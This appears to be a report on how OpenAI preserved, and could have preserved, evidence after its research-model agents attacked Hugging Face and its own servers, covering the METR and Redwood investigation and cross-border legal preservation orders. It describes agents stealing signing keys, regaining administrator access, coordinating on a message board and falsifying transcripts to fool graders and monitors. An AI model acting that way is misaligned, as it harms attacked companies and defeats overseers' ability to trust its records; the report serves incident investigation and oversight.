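Rekeying means replacing encryption keys. OpenAI had good reason to do it because on July 19 the agents had read 956 secrets from a service it used to store credentials. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of those secrets protected model weights. New keys on the restricted copies wouldn't stop someone from opening an old backup with an old key. Destroying the old key would prevent that, but it would also make any evidence that existed only in the backup unreadable.

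On July 29, four days after OpenAI stopped training and using the main model, it found another checkpoint that its first search had missed. This checkpoint had low traffic, so a search that concentrated on busy servers could have overlooked it.

It is also unclear which checkpoints the lockdown covered. OpenAI stopped training and running the derivative models, but says only that it moved the "affected family" of checkpoints to restricted storage. It doesn't say whether that family included a different internal model whose agents regained administrator access on July 19. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that METR estimates powered about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, remained in use.

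Investigators may also need checkpoints from before the incident. In a post accompanying the report, OpenAI says it began training several new research models in May and June. Its technical review found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one training run. Checkpoints from several stages of that run could help investigators test when the behavior developed and what changed it, but OpenAI doesn't say how many it kept.

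OpenAI may have taken the steps that the report omits. A public map of where the weights and backups are stored would help thieves, and the report is mainly about the security failure and the models' behavior. But outsiders can't tell from the report whether the freeze was complete. OpenAI could confidentially give a regulator a manifest and a list of storage settings.

### When retained data helps the next intruder

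Leftover data can be dangerous even when it contains no model weights. On July 13, agents stole a key that the package server used to sign administrator credentials. They left key material, along with the means to decrypt it and code for using it, in a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found this material and created a new administrator credential, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

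The cache preserved a record of the incident, but its messages also gave later agents some of the techniques used in it. METR found that a later group of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method that earlier agents had developed for proving who had written a message.

A team can avoid this by copying the cache into sealed storage, removing the dangerous files from the live system and replacing every exposed key. Deleting the cache without a copy would protect the server but harm the investigation. Replacing the signing key matters even if the team removes the files, because an agent may already have copied them.

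OpenAI hadn't detected the theft when the later agents found the key, so it had no particular reason to search for leftovers. A rule blocking anonymous reads of every cache would have helped even if nobody knew about the theft.

### A file deleted on July 13

If an agent deleted a file at noon UTC on July 13 from storage with a seven-day soft-delete period, the file would expire at noon on July 20, just under 24 hours after the alert that began OpenAI's main response. Staff started stopping the tests at 17:37 on July 19, so they would have had a little over 18 hours left to find and restore the file.

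OpenAI doesn't say which grace periods its storage used. The table applies the same hypothetical seven-day period to files deleted at noon on three dates.

| File deleted | File expires | Time left at the July 19 alert | Time left at noon on July 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | July 15 | None | None |
| July 13 | July 20 | Just under 1 day | None |
| July 17 | July 24 | Just under 5 days | 1 day |

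By the time the weights were locked down, it would therefore have been too late to restore anything deleted on the last day of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day to ask whether its own data had been affected. If OpenAI had placed a general hold and searched for deleted files on July 17, it would have had three days to recover the file deleted on July 13, but it didn't yet suspect its own agents.

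A 30-day period would have kept that file until August 12, and a 90-day period until October 11. Periods this long could be affordable for logs, configuration files and a few selected checkpoints.

### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, studying how the agents behaved and worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the records the researchers examined dated from July 7 or later.

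OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning, commands and results, and added about 200 more during the first visit. These transcripts came from searches for signs of the intrusion, and further checks showed they contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack.

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that appeared to have used the main message board. The search produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought their total to about 1,300. To test whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had created each one. They found the action for 93 messages and probably identified the agents behind another six. METR concluded that the collection held a little over 90% of the activity on that board from July 7 to 13.

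A manifest can't show whether its own list is complete. Comparing two independent sets of records can reveal missing files, so it is a useful test for preserved evidence in general.

The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times with the time and computing budget available. The investigators estimated them from points where an agent had seen the current time, for example in a reply from a website. In about 139,000 tests against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Preserving the original timestamps would have avoided this work.

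The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI said it had made the main research model unavailable to its own researchers too. This lockdown reduced the chance of misuse, but it also prevented the investigators from running the model to test it. An exception for authorized investigators could have allowed them to run it on an isolated machine.

The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, mostly to analyze transcripts too long for people to read in full. METR warned that this analysis contained errors and that the investigators couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model, since other instances of it had taken part in the attack.

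Commercial models had refused to analyze the attack commands, so Hugging Face analyzed them with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in its attack log from leaving the company.

### Preserved records can be false

At least 96 of METR's transcripts, or about 7%, showed clear evidence that agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. Agents had learned to make the transcript show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused. The transcript instead showed "SPOOFTEST", and the command finished immediately.

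The agents mainly aimed to fool the automated program they believed would grade their work. METR found only small tests of the technique and no case where an agent successfully rewrote its transcript afterward. But it warned that a more sophisticated falsification might leave no obvious sign, and that its search had missed at least one known case.

OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately received. METR found altered results in the transcripts it received, so OpenAI and METR may be describing different records. Investigators should therefore check which system produced each log and whether the agent could change the information before that system recorded it.

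Hashing wouldn't expose a result that an agent falsified before anyone hashed the transcript. To detect it, investigators would need another record, such as a log from the target server or a network device that the agent didn't control. The agent's reasoning can also help, because several agents described the falsification as they tested it.

Some transcripts were incomplete. They could lose recent activity when an agent's container, its isolated working environment, reset to an earlier state. METR estimated that these resets removed about 3% to 4% of the activity that took place after agents had found the message board. Some transcripts also ended early.

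The message board may have changed before anyone preserved it. OpenAI collected the investigators' copy on July 20, the day after agents gained administrator access to the server. METR thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but couldn't rule it out, because it hadn't received the transcripts from July 19. Daily copies in an account the agents couldn't reach would have let investigators check for changes.

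### Access and disagreements over disclosure

In late July, METR proposed that investigators of serious AI incidents get much broader access than the investigators had at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, which METR expected could take weeks or months to carry out in full.

| What a full inquiry needs | What the investigators had |
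|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or working environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | No; the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
| For deeper inquiries, tests that remove parts of the training data | No, for the same reason |

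The tests in the last row would require OpenAI to preserve training data, code and suitable starting checkpoints as well as the final weights. If OpenAI preserved only the model that took part in the attack, investigators could not establish which part of its training caused the behavior.

On July 24, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that critics wanted more information and that OpenAI had promised to publish a technical report after a review overseen by its Safety and Security Committee. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

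Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's August report omitted the prompt given to the agents, contained no code or real examples of their messages, and was less technical than Hugging Face's account. She also noted that OpenAI had set narrow dates for the outside investigation. Those dates excluded both the checkpoint lockdown and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems.

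OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some editing decisions, but it stood by its findings.

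METR praised OpenAI's cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, shared more records when they found gaps and raised their limit on AI use tenfold. This cooperation supports METR's account of the message board, but the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but doesn't say whether they inspected the restricted storage or searched for remaining copies of the weights.

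## Legal powers to order preservation across borders

OpenAI decided for itself which checkpoints and logs to keep after the July attack. A government can instead order a developer, or the company that stores its data, to preserve evidence. But lawmakers wrote most of these powers before large AI models existed, often with email accounts in mind, and some may not cover model weights.

### Preserving data and handing it over

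A preservation order requires the recipient to keep data intact, while a production order requires the recipient to hand it over. Investigators often use a preservation order first, because it usually takes less justification and protects the data while they prepare the production order.

A cloud provider can preserve a checkpoint without reading it, either by copying the 512 files to protected storage or by blocking their deletion, for instance with a legal hold. This works even if the customer encrypted the files before uploading them. Handing over useful evidence is harder, because somebody has to decrypt the files and often has to pick out the relevant ones.

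Under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a provider must preserve evidence when a government agency asks, but the agency needs a warrant, or a subpoena or court order with advance notice to the customer, to see the contents of the customer's stored files. The agency can sometimes delay that notice. If a provider challenges a disclosure demand because complying would break the law of certain partner countries, it normally has to keep the data during the challenge but doesn't have to produce it.

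A preservation order usually requires less than a freeze. The Budapest Convention is a cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the treaty's official commentary, defines preservation as keeping stored data safe from modification, deterioration and deletion, and adds that this doesn't necessarily make the data inaccessible to legitimate users. A developer could therefore obey an ordinary preservation order and keep running the model. Each country decides whether its orders can also block use.

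The convention's preservation orders cover only data that already exists. If a training job is still running when an order arrives, the order doesn't cover the next day's checkpoints. The convention also doesn't oblige countries to make companies build new tools for saving data that disappears too quickly for their existing tools to preserve. A checkpoint that stays in a training machine's memory for ten minutes could easily be lost for this reason.

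### The main instruments

| Instrument | Who can use it | How long preservation lasts | How fast the recipient must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US request under 18 U.S.C. 2703(f) | Federal, state and local agencies | 90 days, plus 90 on a renewed request | On request, with no deadline in hours or days |
| Budapest Convention | Police, prosecutors or judges, depending on national law | Up to 90 days; countries may allow renewal | Quickly, under national rules |
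| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and prosecutors in criminal proceedings | 60 days, plus a possible 30 | Without undue delay |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | Authorities chosen by each country, once the treaty binds it | Up to 90 days; countries may allow renewal | Quickly, under national rules |

The US preservation request is the simplest. USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve*, a slide for computer professionals, notes that it needs no court order and applies only to existing records. Under U.S. Code section 2713, a provider must preserve the requested customer data if it controls that data, even if it stores the data abroad. An agency with a subpoena or court order for stored communications can also require a backup copy within two business days under the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation*.

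The U.S. Department of Justice's *Seeking Enterprise Customer Data Held by Cloud Service Providers* (2017) advises prosecutors to first seek data from the company that owns it, unless doing so would compromise the investigation. It also suggests having the cloud provider preserve a copy before they contact the company, in case an employee destroys the data after learning of the inquiry. For a model checkpoint, that copy could survive even if an insider with full administrator rights tried to delete it. The paper also warns that some providers lack the tools to preserve one employee's data separately, although a whole storage bucket should be easier to isolate.

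The United States has agreements with Britain and Australia under the 2018 CLOUD Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, authorities in a partner country can send preservation requests directly to providers in the other country.

The Budapest Convention requires each member country either to create a power in its own law to order the preservation of data or to get the same result through search and seizure. When one member preserves data at another's request, it must keep the data for at least 60 days to give the requesting country time to ask for it. Whoever receives a preservation order may also have to keep the order secret. If investigators don't trust the company that holds the data, the Council of Europe considers it safer to seize the data than to send an order that the company could disobey.

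The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since August 18, 2026, in every member state except Denmark. A provider that receives a production order has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. A preservation order lasts 60 days, and the issuing authority can extend it by 30. If the authority confirms within that time that it has requested production, the provider must keep the data for as long as it takes to fulfill the request.

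A prosecutor in one EU country can send these orders to a provider's office or legal representative in another. The text published by EU Monitor applies regardless of where the data is stored. Penalties can reach 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026).

In March, the European Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states for failing to report that they had fully put the directive accompanying the e-Evidence Regulation into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). The directive requires providers to name a contact to receive orders under the regulation. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* advises providers that a country's delay doesn't excuse them from complying.

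The UN Cybercrime Convention contains a similar power. The draft on the Cyber Policy Portal has the same 90-day maximum as the Budapest Convention and also lets countries renew orders. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Signing it doesn't oblige a country to create the power. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and far fewer than 40 countries had ratified it by early 2026, so investigators would need to check the current count before relying on it.

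### Weights that a company keeps for itself

A developer can keep weights in rented cloud storage or on its own servers, and the choice affects which orders reach them.

The US preservation request applies to companies that provide communication services or a "remote computing service". The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines a remote computing service as storage or processing offered to the public. A cloud provider fits this definition, and the developer is its customer. The disclosure rules also cover material that the provider's computers create by processing what a customer sent. That could include model weights trained on rented machines from an uploaded dataset.

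A developer that stores weights on its own servers isn't offering that storage to anyone. If it also runs a public chatbot, it may count as a provider for its users' conversations. An agency could then argue that the law's phrase "records and other evidence in its possession", which could include the weights if read alone, covers them. But the surrounding law concerns customers' communications and records, so the developer would have a good argument that the request doesn't apply.

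The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention covers more, because it defines computer data broadly enough to include programs and lets authorities order anyone who possesses or controls the data to preserve it. National laws that follow it closely would cover weights on a developer's own servers. These laws apply only to specific criminal investigations, such as one into a suspected break-in, so they would not cover a safety inquiry with no suspected crime.

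The EU's orders go to service providers, which include cloud and hosting companies, according to it-daily's *EU E-Evidence Regulation Now Fully in Force*. Bird & Bird's *e–Evidence Regulation* lists four types of evidence: subscriber data, IP addresses, traffic data and content. A customer's checkpoint in a rented storage bucket would most likely count as content. But an order must concern data from a service offered in the EU, so it is poorly suited to an unreleased research model on the developer's own machines.

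| Instrument | Weights in rented cloud storage | Weights on the developer's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| US request under 2703(f) | Probably, through the cloud provider | Doubtful |
| National order based on the Budapest Convention | Yes, in a criminal investigation | Yes, in a criminal investigation |
| EU preservation order | Probably, through the cloud provider | Probably not, if the model is unreleased |
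| National order based on the UN convention | Probably, once in force | Probably, once in force |

US authorities can still reach weights on a developer's own servers through a search warrant, a subpoena or the general duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit. State attorneys general relied on subpoenas and the duty to keep evidence with OpenAI.

### What the attorneys general demanded from OpenAI

On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the attack on Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The states were mostly southern and midwestern, and included Iowa, Alabama, Florida and Texas.

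They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material:

1. The intrusion itself, including other accounts and services used in it
2. How OpenAI discovered it
3. The "pre-release model" involved
4. Internal reviews and public statements
5. Cases in which models used exposed credentials on other services
6. Evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks
7. Earlier unauthorized intrusions by OpenAI's models or agents
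8. Notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves
9. Policies and oversight for safe evaluations
10. Concerns and recommendations about extra safeguards
11. The staff involved in any of these matters or aware of them

The third category is broad enough to cover the model's weights, its earlier checkpoints and the records of who used them. The attorneys general didn't mention replicas, backups or expiry rules, or say how many checkpoints OpenAI should keep. For a hypothetical 30-day training run that saves 155 full checkpoints a day, keeping them all would take about 26 petabytes and cost roughly $520,000 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte. The developer would probably want to negotiate which checkpoints to keep.

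The letter is a request and cites no law requiring OpenAI to preserve the material. But it warns that failing to do so could lead to sanctions for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence that a party should have kept. In US courts, the duty to preserve generally begins when a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. OpenAI could hardly argue that it didn't foresee one after 15 attorneys general had written that it might have broken state and federal law.

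Federal judges can order measures to make up for lost electronic evidence if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, or even decide the case against it. State courts have their own rules. Ignoring the letter would carry no immediate penalty, but a court could impose consequences later.

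Alabama announced a binding demand on August 24, three weeks after the letter (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) cites the state's law on deceptive trade practices, prohibits OpenAI from destroying or losing relevant documents and requires it to report any loss immediately. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why.

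The subpoena covers all materials on the pre-release model. Its definition of a document comes from the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which numbers set down in any form are writing, so a file of weights arguably qualifies. The definition also includes duplicates and earlier versions. If OpenAI was still deleting copies of its checkpoints when the subpoena arrived, deleting even identical copies without Alabama's agreement would have been risky.

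The standard delivery instructions, which require an image of each page at 300 dots per inch, suit office documents better than models. At 500 numbers a page, the 400 billion weights in the example checkpoint would fill 800 million pages. Alabama can agree to another format. Inspection on an isolated machine would be more useful and would expose the weights to fewer people.

California's attorney general, who hadn't signed the August letter, also subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026).

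### Evidence duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer than these general powers to prohibiting tampering with an AI system after an incident. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

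The provider has to inform the authorities before making the change, but Article 73 alone doesn't require it to get their permission or make a sealed copy first. The wording also concerns alterations made as part of an investigation, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover an urgent fix or a scheduled deletion, although either could destroy the same evidence.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different rule. That is much longer than a 30-day default, but the logs may already be deleted if an investigation starts in the seventh month.

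High-risk systems include software used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties for the software to December 2, 2027, and those for the safety components to August 2, 2028. A general-purpose model isn't automatically a high-risk system. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents, but it has no equivalent ban on altering the model.

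The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. OpenAI's unreleased research model therefore probably fell outside Article 73, even though its agents attacked a real company.

### When another law requires deletion

On May 13, 2025, in the copyright case *New York Times v. OpenAI*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and separate ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. Unlike a request under 2703(f), the order also covered logs that didn't yet exist.

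The news publishers argued that deleted conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. OpenAI replied that the order broke its privacy commitments to users and went far beyond what the case needed. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The order didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or to business customers whose contracts ruled out data retention.

OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October, but it still had to keep logs already saved under the order. The publishers had to win a separate dispute to see any conversations, and in January 2026 Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed.

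European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a company can keep data that it needs for legal claims or that EU or national law requires it to keep. A US court order doesn't by itself count as such a requirement, so the company would usually have to rely on the exception for legal claims. In some cases the law also lets a company store disputed data but bars most other uses of it, which is close to a freeze.

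The Council of Europe's commentary similarly read the EU's earlier privacy directives as requiring companies to delete data they no longer needed, while still allowing countries to order the preservation of specified data for a specific investigation. An indefinite hold on every user's chats is much harder to justify on that basis than a hold on one checkpoint and the logs of one incident.

Duties to delete and to preserve data can also conflict over model weights. In December 2024, the EU's data-protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous, and that a regulator might order the erasure of a model developed unlawfully. A developer could then be told to delete a model that another authority demands as evidence. The developer should ask both authorities to accept a sealed copy before it deletes anything.

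### The privacy objection

Orin Kerr, a US law professor, argues in *The Fourth Amendment Limits of Internet Content Preservation* (2021) that preserving someone's account is itself a seizure, because the provider acts for the government and takes away the account holder's control. The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, would then ordinarily require probable cause at the moment of preservation. Kerr would still let investigators freeze an account briefly while they draft a warrant application, but he objects to requests made with no specific suspicion.

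A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to such preservation requests in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court reasoned that preservation hadn't meaningfully interfered with Rosenow's possession of his data and hadn't let the government see any of it without further legal process. Kerr objects that this reasoning would let the government order a copy of everyone's account at any time. He also notes that the court didn't hear the main arguments against its position because the parties hadn't fully briefed the issue.

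Judge Wang gave a similar answer in the ChatGPT case when a user who tried to intervene called her order a mass surveillance program. She replied that it only made a private company keep data for a lawsuit, and that courts aren't law enforcement agencies. Still, users who had deleted sensitive conversations faced a risk of theft or later disclosure that they hadn't accepted.

The reasoning in *Rosenow* is strongest when the provider makes a copy and leaves the original in use. A full freeze would stop a developer from running or training its own model, which interferes with possession. Authorities that want a full freeze would need the developer's consent or stronger legal grounds than a preservation request.

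### One checkpoint in three countries

Suppose a US developer keeps the 5.6 TB checkpoint in Virginia, with replicas in Frankfurt and Montreal, all in buckets run by one US cloud provider. Investigators are looking into a break-in by the model. Each of the following takes effect on March 2, 2027.

| Replica | Legal step | Preservation ends | With an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | US request to the cloud provider | May 31 | August 29 |
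| Frankfurt | EU order, sent by a German prosecutor to the provider's representative in Ireland | May 1 | May 31, or later if a production request follows |
| Montreal | Canadian preservation at US request, under the Budapest Convention | May 1 at the earliest | Depends on Canadian law |

The US request could cover all three replicas, wherever they are stored, because the same provider controls them. The German prosecutor's order isn't limited to Frankfurt either. If the provider's only EU office were in Germany, the prosecutor would use German law instead.

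The investigators should still name all three buckets, along with old versions, snapshots and backups. A provider asked to preserve "the checkpoint" might copy only the current version in Virginia and reasonably think it has complied. The request should also cover the encryption keys. If the developer holds them elsewhere, the investigators would need to send the developer a separate demand.

These steps may not stop the developer from running the model from Frankfurt, and they do not cover a fourth copy on the developer's own servers in Montreal. Canadian authorities could order the developer's local subsidiary to preserve that copy, or a US authority could subpoena the parent company. Alabama's subpoena, for example, covers documents within OpenAI's control wherever they are.

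If nobody renews the Frankfurt order, the provider's duty under it ends on May 1, and any expiry rule the provider had suspended could start deleting files again. The US request would still apply for another month. But if a European regulator had meanwhile ordered the developer to erase the model, the lapse would remove a clear EU legal ground for keeping the replica. The German prosecutor should therefore extend the order or request production in April, before the two authorities' demands conflict.
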